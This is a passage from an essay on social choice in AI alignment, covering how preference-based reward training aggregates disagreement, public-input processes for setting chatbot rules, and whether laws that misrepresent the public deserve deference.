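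Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method ranks answers by their Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. A survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), gives a short proof. At the best fit, changing one answer's score slightly does not improve the fit, which requires for every answer *y* that

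average of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = average share who prefer *y* to *z*,

where both averages run over the answers *z* that people might compare with *y*. The right-hand side is *y*'s Borda count on a different scale, and the left-hand side rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises. So an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Ernst Zermelo had found the same equation in 1929, when he was working out how to rate the players in a tournament.

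Fitting the model to the 100 people gives scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C.

| | People who agree | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 55% | 37% |
| A is better than C | 55% | 73% |
| B is better than C | 100% | 82% |

The prediction for each pair is badly wrong, but A's average is 55% in both columns, as the equation requires. The next stage of training can then magnify the gap between the scores. In the ideal case, it multiplies how often the model gives each answer by a number proportional to e^(*kr*), where *k* measures how strongly the developer trains the model toward higher scores. If the model gave A and B equally often at first and *k* is 10, it ends up giving B about 200 times as often as A.

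B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves, and they note the standard complaint that this rewards blandness. Whether B deserves to win depends partly on what C is. If C is a real alternative, the 45 people who rank it above A strongly dislike A. If C is just a clumsier wording of B, their ranking shows only that they prefer B to A, while the majority prefers A.

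A small change in preparing the data, which an engineer might regard as removing noise, can also reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's choice from each pair of answers. Training then ranks answers by how many others they beat, which is called the Copeland rule. Here A beats both B and C, so A wins and a different group gets its way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate another problem using the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including this information lowers the welfare of each of 80 well-off students by 1 unit and raises the welfare of each of 20 poorer students by 50. Including it produces a net gain of 920 units, but 80 of the 100 students prefer answers without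 it, so the chatbot learns from their comparisons to leave it out.

They also proved that no method can always identify the answer with the highest average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. Standard training does rank answers correctly when disagreement is like random noise with the same spread for every answer. This condition is much more plausible for judgments about a paragraph's clarity than for views on abortion or college grants.

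The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 45 honestly rank B over A over C, A wins, but if they pretend to prefer C to A, B wins. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot's answers on a political question might have a strong one.

### When everyone agrees and training disagrees

Real reward models cannot set the score of each answer independently, because they calculate scores from features of the text. This also lets them score answers nobody has compared. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of the features, and asked whether training then meets two conditions. The first is unanimity, Arrow's third condition. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if the majority's preferences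 form a ranking and the reward model can produce that ranking, it does so. They proved that standard training and a broad family of similar methods can violate both conditions.

An example simpler than the one in their proof shows how this happens. Four answers differ in detail and warmth, both measured from a neutral starting point.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 |
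| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Sixty people like both detail and warmth but care four times as much about warmth, so they rank W over X over Z over Y. Forty people dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank Z over Y over X over W. All 100 prefer Z to Y, but the best-fitting model gives detail a weight of about 0.19 and warmth about 0.13, so Y scores 0 and Z scores just below it. The other five of the six pairs involve large differences, and those pairs determine the weights. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

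For the same reason, this particular mistake would hardly matter to anyone. The theorem shows that violations are possible, not that they are common or serious, and Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical. Still, every standard voting rule meets the unanimity condition, so it is surprising that training can fail it. Halpern and colleagues report that later work showed more complex reward models can fail it too.

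A rule that keeps only the majority's verdicts gives pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that no such rule can guarantee unanimity when scores are weighted sums. Such a rule treats a preference shared by 51 of 100 people the same as one shared by all 100. Their own method fills the ranking from first place to last, choosing for each position the answer that beats the most others, as long as the reward model can produce the resulting ranking and the ranking respects every unanimous preference. This method satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and unanimity.

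*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another method, which turns majority preferences into constraints on the reward model and solves them together. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it but never drops a unanimous one. Any reward model that satisfies the remaining constraints meets both of Ge and colleagues' conditions and gives the top rank to any answer that beats every other by majority vote. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) defines the two conditions for the more realistic case in which each person compares only some of the pairs.

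Near-copies cause a different kind of failure. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that standard training can be sensitive to how many of them end up in the data. In the flood example, the three budgets tie under the Borda count because each is preferred by two-thirds of people in one comparison and a third in the other. If we add a second wording of the medium budget, and people are evenly split between the two wordings, the low budget gets an average of 56% support across its comparisons, each medium version gets 50% and the high budget gets 44%. The low budget now leads because the medium budget, which it beats, appears twice.

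Giving each wording half the weight would restore the tie. Procaccia and colleagues proposed a general version, in which an answer counts for less when many others are similar to it. The developer still has to decide what makes two answers similar.

### How much welfare is lost

Gölz and colleagues measured how badly training can serve people on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility that was possible. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person who values two answers at *u* and *v* picks the first with probability σ(β(*u* − *v*)), where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer.

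They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 5, this is about 2.5. Suppose 20 people in 100 value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80 value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first answer's average utility is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the others' 0.08. But when people compare it with any other answer, they split almost exactly 50–50. The 20 choose it nearly every time, while the 80 vote against it only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. Since every comparison is split about evenly, no method could find the best answer, however many people took part.

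Standard training can do worse than this limit, with about twice the distortion when β is large. Gölz and colleagues guarantee in general only that its distortion won't exceed the square of the limit, which is 6.4 when β is 5. When developers also keep the trained model close to the original, as they normally do, distortion can grow exponentially with β. The scores fit best for the answers people compared most often, but the original model may hardly ever produce those answers. The trained model is then mostly limited to other answers, whose scores may be badly wrong. It is an open question whether this can happen when the answers people compare come from the original model itself.

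These worst cases show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot solve the problem, though not how much welfare is lost with existing chatbots. Asking each person for slightly more information might solve it. According to Halpern and colleagues, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each person can be enough to work out how many people hold each set of preferences. The time people take to choose may also help show how strongly they feel.

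### Lotteries and other training rules

Any method that gives each answer a single score cannot represent a cycle. In the flood example, the reward model gives all three budgets the same score, as it would if everyone were indifferent between them. An alternative is to choose by lottery. A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each option so that no option or other lottery would beat it on average in majority comparisons. For the flood barrier, each budget gets a probability of one-third.

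Among Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, A leads B by 1 vote, B leads C by 3 and C leads A by 7. The maximal lottery gives B a probability of 7/11, A 3/11 and C 1/11. C, which wins the Borda count, is the least likely choice. When one option beats each of the others, the lottery gives it a probability of 1, so the group of 100 people would always get A.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training. Developers train the model against versions of itself, rather than fitting a score, until no permitted rival produces answers that people would prefer more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the lowest distortion possible, even when the model has to stay close to the original. That is a strong argument for using it, at least where people disagree about values. But Nash learning still relies on majority comparisons, so the college chatbot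 would leave out Pell Grants. Two people who ask the same question may also get different answers by chance. Conitzer and colleagues think this could be fairer on controversial questions than always giving the same answer, but it would be harder to justify to someone whose loan application depended on which answer they got.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested this on data in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from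 68.2% to 66.2%. That rule effectively gives a veto to whoever likes an answer least, which is sensible for bomb-making instructions but much less so for a question about gay marriage.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose a rule openly, using findings from social choice theory about each one, and should decide just as carefully whom to ask and what to ask them. Choosing the rule by vote would raise the same question, because that vote would also need a rule. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reserves its highest level of democracy for systems in which the public also controls when and how to use democratic processes.

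### Learning from laws that already combine preferences

A developer who takes Nay's advice and trains a model on statutes inherits the rules legislatures use to combine conflicting values. The developer may then use a second rule to combine those statutes in training.

Suppose ten states have 100 people each. In six of them, 55 people prefer policy A to policy B and 45 prefer B to A, so the legislature enacts A. In the other four, everyone prefers B, and the legislature enacts B. Six of the ten laws enact A, but 670 of the 1,000 people prefer B. If the developer treats each law as one vote, the model learns that A is more popular. Each legislature followed its majority, so the mistake comes from combining the results again across states.

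Weighting each law by the state's population would not help here, because the states are the same size. The developer would need to know how many people in each state preferred B, and a statute doesn't record that. It also doesn't record anyone's second choice, so the developer could not calculate a Borda count from the laws. Even the first choice may be uncertain if legislators traded votes or someone controlled the agenda.

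How serious this problem is depends on how the AI uses the law. A system that treats law as a constraint can follow the statute that applies where it acts, so it doesn't need to combine different states' laws. The problem arises when a developer treats many laws as evidence of a general value and trains one model on all of them. It also arises when a developer treats law as a settlement, because people in the six states have reason to accept A from their own legislature, but not a blend of ten states' laws that no legislature passed and no electorate can repeal.

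Near-copies are a problem for law too, because legislatures often borrow from one another or from a model bill. If thirty states copy the same clause, the training data contain it thirty times, even though some legislatures may have debated it for months and others may have barely read it. The developer has to decide whether to count the copies as thirty decisions or one, and can't tell from the text because it is the same either way.

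## Can surveys and citizen panels correct what the law gets wrong?

A developer who knows that laws misrepresent the public can trust some laws more than others, or can ask people directly. Nay wants researchers to weight laws by their expressive power, but the only criterion he offers is that recent legislation may better reflect what citizens think now. He also mentions techniques for making machine-learning systems fairer by adjusting the training data, the training process or the finished model's predictions. Those techniques require a definition of a fair result, and nobody has produced one for the legal record.

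### Weighting laws by expressive power

One way to measure a law's expressive power is to divide the chance that it would pass if most people wanted it by the chance that it would pass if they didn't. Suppose legislators pass a certain kind of proposal 60% of the time when most people want it and 20% of the time when they don't. The ratio is 3, so someone who thought majority support was as likely as not before seeing the law should now put the chance at 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If lobbyists could get such laws passed half the time without majority support, the ratio would be 60/50, or 1.2, and the chance would be about 55%.

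Nobody can observe these ratios, so a developer would have to estimate them from features of each law. Nay suggests using a law's age, but a developer who did so would badly underrate the oldest criminal laws. Nearly everyone supports the laws against murder and theft, and legislatures seldom vote on them again because almost nobody wants to repeal them. The developer would also overrate emergency laws. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It may have matched public opinion that autumn, but opinions formed in fear soon after an attack are a poor guide to people's lasting values.

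Support from opposing parties looks more promising, because the influence of one party's donors can't easily explain it. But parties also agree on matters that few voters follow. Legislators of both American parties have protected sugar growers from foreign competition for decades, at a small cost to every household that buys sugar. Popular policies can also fail to win support from both parties. No Republican in Congress voted for the 2022 act that lets Medicare negotiate drug prices, although polls found that most Republican voters supported such negotiations. The bill also contained many other measures, and a party may oppose a popular measure to deny its rivals a victory.

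The adoption of a law by many jurisdictions is weak evidence of public opinion if something else led them all to adopt it. In 1984 Congress decided to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had raised its minimum age to 21. The higher limit was popular, but the states needed the money either way. The fifty state laws are therefore only slightly stronger evidence of public opinion than the act of Congress alone.

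A referendum avoids most vote trading, but its result still depends on the rules for passing a measure. In 2024, 57% of Florida's voters supported an amendment to protect abortion rights. It failed because Florida requires 60%, so a ban on most abortions after six weeks stayed in force. A model that gave extra weight to laws that survived a referendum would overestimate support for that ban. A measure that passes can also mislead if opinion later changes. Californians banned same-sex marriage in 2008 with 52% of the vote, but about 63% voted in 2024 to remove the ban from the state constitution.

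Agreement with polls is the most direct signal of whether a law reflects public values, but relying on it would undervalue laws that protect unpopular people. When the US Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the Constitution protects burning the American flag, polls showed that most Americans wanted to make it a crime. Weighting the ruling by those polls would discard it as unrepresentative, even though it applies the principle of free speech, which most Americans say they value.

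Polls can also only help weight laws on issues that have been polled, and on those issues the developer could use the poll and ignore the law. A developer could instead use the polled issues to learn which features of a law go with majority support, then weight the unpolled laws by those features. This is probably the best method available, but pollsters tend to ask about prominent issues, where policy matches opinion more often. If recent laws matched majority opinion 70% of the time on polled issues and 50% of the time on the rest, the developer would assume a 70% match for thousands of unpolled laws when the true rate was 50%.

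### A policy for chatbots in two weeks

Nay imagines humanity settling on an ethical theory for AI through a council in which every affected person takes part and respects the outcome. He calls this "not even remotely practical". Researchers have since tried smaller versions, asking a sample of people narrower questions than which ethical theory is right.

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues had the American public write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each subject had its own run, with 1,500 or 1,600 people recruited online to match the census. A run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. A citizens' assembly, in which a representative sample of citizens studies an issue and makes recommendations, can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of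 dollars or more.

In each run, a first group of 250 to 300 people learned about the issue, wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so a statistical model estimated how each person would have voted on the rest. The researchers scored each answer by how much the demographic group that liked it least agreed with it, and kept the highest-scoring answers. GPT-4 turned those answers into draft clauses. Experts revised the draft, a second group of 250 to 300 people commented on it, and another 1,000 people voted on the final version.

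The guidelines won 75% support for medical advice, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts. Support was between 70% and 75% even in the least favourable group by age, gender, religion, race, education or party. The researchers chose vaccines, a subject that divides Americans politically, to see whether the process could find common ground. Among Democrats, Republicans and independents, at least 72% of each group supported the vaccine guidelines.

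However, the voters were given only one set of guidelines, as in the school budget votes that Romer and Rosenthal studied. The voters' support shows that they found the guidelines acceptable, but not whether they would have preferred a different set. The organisers also had much control over the agenda. They wrote the educational material, chose which draft clauses to keep, and found the experts through their own contacts. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased organisers could damage the legitimacy of the process, and that it does not directly handle issues that must be decided without consensus.

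### Training a model on the public's principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) went further and trained a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the project together. Its 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region. They voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after voting on 30. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that they thought a constitution couldn't meet, which left 275.

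The votes revealed two groups with different patterns of opinion, one about twice as large as the other. To choose statements that both groups liked, the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

If 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group support another statement, its overall support is about the same, but it scores 0.67. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would go into the constitution. The researchers chose that cut-off only because it gave the public's constitution 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

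*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern the model for everyone. Multiplying the shares is a partial answer, because a statement that most of the smaller group rejects will fail however popular it is in the larger one. But it protects only people who vote alike often enough to show up as a group. Wheelchair users who were spread evenly across both groups would get no protection from it. (In this case the public did adopt a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution lacked.)

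Huang and colleagues then trained two copies of a model that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public's version emphasized impartiality more. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

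The researchers also gave both models questions from American opinion surveys. The model with the public's constitution gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, as one would expect from principles about impartiality. If so, comparing a model's opinions with the public's can make the model look like a failure when it is behaving as the public asked.

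Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether a model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Leaving those conflicts open is a serious gap because hardly anyone opposes honesty or kindness, and people disagree mainly about which should give way. The researchers may have found high agreement largely because they asked about one principle at a time.

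### An AI mediator and the Model Spec

Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind approached disagreement more directly in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, and tested it with more than 5,000 people, mostly in small groups discussing questions of British public policy. Members wrote their opinions, and the mediator drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse. The members then criticised the draft they liked best, and the mediator revised it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. The researchers found the same in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample. But a group can agree on a statement because it is vague, just as legislators can agree on a "reasonable" cut in emissions.

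OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. Judging examples was easier than reading the whole Spec, and it showed what people wanted in particular cases, which Collective Constitutional AI could not.

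OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Spec matches people's opinions, because some of the agreement could come from the ranking model's earlier training. OpenAI notes that the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

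Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal review accepted some of them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports a change to the guidance on political content. OpenAI did not adopt requests for political content tailored to particular audiences or for erotica for adults. Part of its reasoning was that people who judge one answer at a time cannot see the large-scale effects of a million such answers, including political manipulation. That is a good reason not to treat people's rankings as final. But the participants never got to reconsider their views in light of that argument, and OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them.

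Newer projects try to keep public input going after the first consultation. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that citizens repeatedly revise a model's constitution and mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreements. In their simulation, the process withstood bad faith from half of all citizens, as long as three-quarters of the deliberative body had good intentions. Because simulated citizens behave as their programmers specify, the simulation tests the rules of the process but gives little evidence of how real people would use them.

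*Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent people. Each agent starts from one person's views, so participation is no longer limited to people who have time to attend. The main danger is that the agents will reflect the underlying model more than their owners. GPT-6-sol's invented Americans often gave nearly identical answers, which suggests this could happen. An agent given a real person's views should do better, but a developer would have to test this on questions that person has not yet answered.

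### Are polls better evidence than laws?

Poll results do depend on wording, which is partly why Nay ranks polls below legislation. Interviewers for the General Social Survey ask some Americans whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and ask others the same question about "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s about a quarter of the first group said the country spent too little, compared with nearly two-thirds of the second.

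People also answer questions they have never thought about. The political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although no such act existed. Konya and colleagues' results on vaccines may reflect the same problem. They estimate that 55% of participants agreed that an AI should give people all the available information when doctors disagree about a vaccine, and that 55% agreed that it should avoid the topic altogether. If both estimates are right, at least one participant in ten agreed with both statements.

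Survey respondents face no consequences for a wrong answer. Someone can tell a pollster that the government should spend more on everything and tax less, but a legislature has to pass a budget. This difference is the strongest point in favour of law, and McAdams's argument about legislators who fear losing their seats depends on it. But the same fear leads legislators to listen most closely to people who vote, donate and organise. A pollster can interview non-citizens, prisoners and sixteen-year-olds and count each of them equally.

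Polls and laws are more useful together because they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose the law with a ratio of 3 is checked against a poll that identifies the majority correctly 80% of the time, which has a ratio of 80/20 = 4. If the poll also shows majority support, the combined ratio is 3 × 4 = 12, and the chance of real majority support rises from 75% to 92%. If the poll shows majority opposition, the ratio is 3/4 and the chance falls to 43%. That disagreement gives the developer a reason to investigate the law, and the developer may find that a lobby wrote it or that the pollster asked a misleading question.

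Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two errors are independent. The errors are linked when politicians' slogans shape both the statute and the poll question, or when people approve of a law because they grew up with it.

### What deliberation adds, and whom it loses

Deliberation addresses two weaknesses of polls, because participants learn about the issue and hear from people who disagree. Someone who opposes foreign aid because they overestimate its cost can learn the real figure. *Habermolt* notes that many people regard the recommendations of citizens' assemblies as more legitimate than those of ordinary legislatures.

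It is harder to show that online versions have the same effect. Konya and colleagues asked people whether they supported the guidelines, had them evaluate each clause, and then asked again. Support rose every time. They treat this as basic evidence that deliberation changed people's minds, but people may come to like a document more after spending time on it. Collective Constitutional AI involved no discussion among participants, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation.

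All of these projects also excluded people before they began. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because an earlier trial without the filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, so the filter may have excluded a large share of the population. Konya and colleagues could reach only people who were online and comfortable with technology. OpenAI's participants had to read English. Three of the four projects drew on one country each, and the fourth did not cover most of the world's languages, so a Bangladeshi factory worker, who has no say in American law, had none in these projects either.

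A panel matched to the census can still be unrepresentative, because the people who agree to take part may differ from their neighbours in ways the census doesn't record. Suppose half the people in every demographic group trust public institutions, and 6% of them accept an invitation to a panel, compared with 2% of the rest. Three-quarters of the panel will then trust public institutions, however carefully the organisers balance age, sex and education. That could decide the panel's answer on whether an AI should defer to official health advice.

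The longer a panel deliberates, the less it resembles the public. After two weekends of briefings, its members know more than the people they represent and may have changed their minds. Their conclusions are evidence of what the public would think if everyone had been through the same process. Those considered views are arguably closer to people's values than quick answers to a pollster, but people who weren't on the panel may not recognise them as their own.

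### Who decides after the public has spoken?

A panel can be representative and well informed and still have no effect. Ovadya and colleagues separate the quality of a process from its power by defining six levels, based on how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to the public.

| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Decides alone |
| L1 | Consults the public when it likes, then decides |
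| L2 | Carries out the public's decision unless it uses a veto it defined in advance |
| L3 | Carries out the public's decision, with no veto |
| L4 | As L3, and set events trigger the process automatically |
| L5 | Also lets the public control when and how to use such processes |

For example, a company at L4 might commit to holding a binding public process on the rules for AI persuasion before each new model release. At L1, it would hold a public process if it wanted advice, and it would choose the question itself.

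Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI was arguably at L1. Anthropic trained a research model on the public's principles and used one clause to train a released model. The project would have reached L2 if Anthropic had set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting the results. OpenAI's 2025 work also fits L1, because OpenAI's staff made the final choice. It led to changes in the Spec that guides released models, but OpenAI did not report whether any model behaved differently afterwards. Konya and colleagues worked under a grant programme run by OpenAI and reported no use of their guidelines in a released model. Tessler and colleagues were not trying to change how a chatbot behaves.

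Giving a process more power does not make it more representative. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but are at L1. The framework therefore assesses how a process is run separately from how much power it has, including whether participants are informed and whether outsiders can manipulate it. Binding a company to a badly run process could be worse than leaving the decision with the company. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision has large effects on people outside the company who cannot easily avoid them.

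By the same measure, learning values from law is less democratic than it looks. A legislature's statutes bind the people they govern, but a developer who uses them as evidence of values still decides how to interpret them. Citizens who think the developer has misread their laws have no vote on that interpretation. Because the laws only inform the developer, this method is at L1, the same level as a survey.

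### Who is the law supposed to represent?

A developer has to decide whose views count before it can say that a law gets the public wrong. Suppose 60% of adults support a night-time curfew for everyone under 18, and most of those under 18 oppose it. If only adults count, the curfew matches what the public wants and needs no correction, but including people aged 14 to 17 could turn the majority against it. A better poll would measure both groups more accurately, but the developer would still have to decide whether to include the teenagers.

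The same is true of aggregation. In the next example, group 1 contains two-thirds of the participants, group 2 contains the rest, and only one of three statements can be included.

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Overall | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 96% | 60% | **84%** | 60% | 0.58 |
| Y | 76% | 76% | 76% | **76%** | 0.58 |
| Z | 86% | 72% | 81% | 72% | **0.62** |

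X would win a simple poll. Y would win under Konya and colleagues' rule, which is based on support in the least favourable group, and Z would win under Huang and colleagues' rule. Each rule reflects a different view of what a majority owes a minority. The two teams also defined groups differently, one by demographics and the other by how people voted, which could also change the result.

Nay turned to law so that developers would not have to make Baum's three decisions themselves, but a developer who corrects the law with surveys has to make them after all. If the developer overrides the law whenever a survey of a different population disagrees with it, the survey's designer decides who counts, rather than the law.

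The problem is more serious in some cases than in others. By any plausible standard of fair representation, Alabama's school spending in 1960 did not reflect what Black parents wanted, and Arizona's abortion ban did not reflect the considered view of Arizonans in 2024. A developer can correct such cases without deciding exactly how much weight a minority or a foreigner should have. The developer can also publish the standard it used, repeat the correction under several others, and report which conclusions change.

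For the conclusions that do change, letting the public choose the standard would raise the boundary problem again. A vote on whether teenagers count might well pass if teenagers could take part, but it might fail if only adults could.

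## Does law deserve deference when it misrepresents the public?

In 1965 the British Parliament ended hanging for murder, although polls showed that most people wanted to keep it. A model that inferred public opinion from the new law would have been wrong. But the law still bound everyone, including judges who supported hanging.

A law can therefore be poor evidence of what people value and still have authority over them. It has authority if people have a duty to obey it because of where it came from, even when they think it is mistaken. By contrast, the principles that about a thousand Americans chose for Anthropic's research model had broad measured support, but nobody has a duty to obey them.

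Authority is also different from enforcement. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff uses "authority gaps" for laws that a state makes and enforces but that don't morally bind the people under them. Democracies may have fewer such gaps, if a law's democratic origin can create a duty to obey it. Philosophers disagree about how it could create that duty, and the disagreement matters most when some people had more influence on the law than others.

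### Majority rule as a fair response to disagreement

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) defends legislatures against judges who strike down their statutes. He imagines a citizen on the losing side of a vote about rights. She asks why some 500 legislators should decide a matter that affects her and a quarter of a billion others, and why the legislators who agreed with her didn't count for more.

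Waldron answers that elections gave every citizen the same say in choosing the legislators. The legislators then decided by majority vote, which favoured no outcome in advance and gave each of their opinions the greatest possible weight consistent with equal weight for all. He thinks the two votes together come reasonably close to a vote of all the citizens. The result on a particular law may still differ from what such a vote would produce, as with hanging, but the losing side had an equal part in the decision.

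Waldron's argument applies only to legislatures in "reasonably good shape". Their institutions must aim at political equality, be designed to serve it, and make a reasonable effort to achieve it, but they needn't be perfect. This standard mostly concerns aims and effort, so research on income and influence can't settle whether Congress meets it. A slight bias towards the affluent is probably compatible with it. Alabama's legislature in 1960 clearly fails it, because of the state's literacy tests for voters. Many real legislatures fall somewhere between these cases, and Waldron gives no measure of how much inequality is too much.

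### Why not toss a coin?

Deciding bills by coin toss would also treat everyone equally, yet nobody wants to make laws that way. The philosopher David Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, concludes that fairness alone can't give a law its authority.

Waldron had anticipated the objection, and replied that majority rule gives each person a better chance of deciding the outcome than a lottery that picks one voter's opinion at random. With 101 voters, each as likely to vote yes as no, a voter has about an 8% chance of breaking a tie, compared with a 1% chance of winning the lottery. But Estlund sees nothing in the idea of fairness that makes a larger chance better, as long as everyone's chance is equal. Favoring larger chances would also be a reason to have tiny legislatures, because with five voters the chance of breaking a tie is 37.5%.

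Waldron instead wants a large, varied assembly that debates before it votes. Estlund points out that size, variety and debate make a wise decision more likely but add nothing to fairness. He proposes that a law binds people when it comes from a fair procedure that tends to get things right more often than chance would. Someone who thinks such a law is wrong then has a better reason to obey it than to obey the result of a coin toss.

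Condorcet showed that a majority can be right more often than its individual members. If 101 legislators vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Unequal influence can remove this advantage. If all 101 follow one lobbyist who is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right only 55% of the time. If a common prejudice instead makes each legislator right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

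Estlund doesn't think his view leads to rule by experts, because people can reasonably doubt the moral expertise of any proposed elite. He admits he hasn't shown that democratic procedures beat chance, and calls this an "important loose end". Whether they do is hard to check, since citizens who disagree about justice will also disagree about which past laws were right. So Estlund explains better than Waldron why unequal influence matters, but his account is harder to apply to an actual legislature.

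### Equality as the source and limit of authority

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011) argues that people who disagree about justice can still treat one another as equals in a way everyone can see. What he calls public equality requires an equal say in making the law, liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and expression, and a minimum of economic resources.

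Democratic decisions get their authority from public equality, so Christiano thinks a decision that clearly violates it has none. Suppose a legislature forbids one citizen, who has done nothing wrong, to vote in an election or two. Christiano thinks the ban carries no weight, because the legislature has rejected the equality on which its authority depended. If every democratic decision carried some weight, the ban's might exceed the fairly small harm to one person. The legislature's other laws still bind people, including unjust ones that don't violate public equality.

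Lobbying seldom violates public equality so openly. If ten manufacturers obtain a tariff while households aren't paying attention, everyone keeps their vote and rights, so by Christiano's standard the tariff is probably still binding. Severe poverty is different, because people need some money to use their rights. If a legislature fails to secure the economic minimum, its authority weakens in general.

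Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, objects that people also need education to use their rights. If an economic minimum counts, a decent education should too, and each such addition widens the range of bad results that can weaken a legislature's authority. It isn't clear that Christiano can keep the value of the procedure separate from the justice of most of its results, as he wanted to.

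### Minorities that always lose

Suppose a town has 100 voters, of whom 20 belong to a minority that always votes together. The minority decides the result when the other 80 split 45 to 35. But if the other 80 vote together against it on every issue, it loses every time, even though each of its votes counts as much as anyone else's.

Losing every vote isn't always an injustice. Waldron mentions American Bolsheviks, who lose because few people agree with them. He distinguishes the people who lost a vote from the people whose rights the vote was about. On abortion these groups differ, since many women oppose abortion rights and many men support them. Waldron worries about votes in which the two groups are the same, as when white legislators outvoted Black legislators on the rights of Black citizens.

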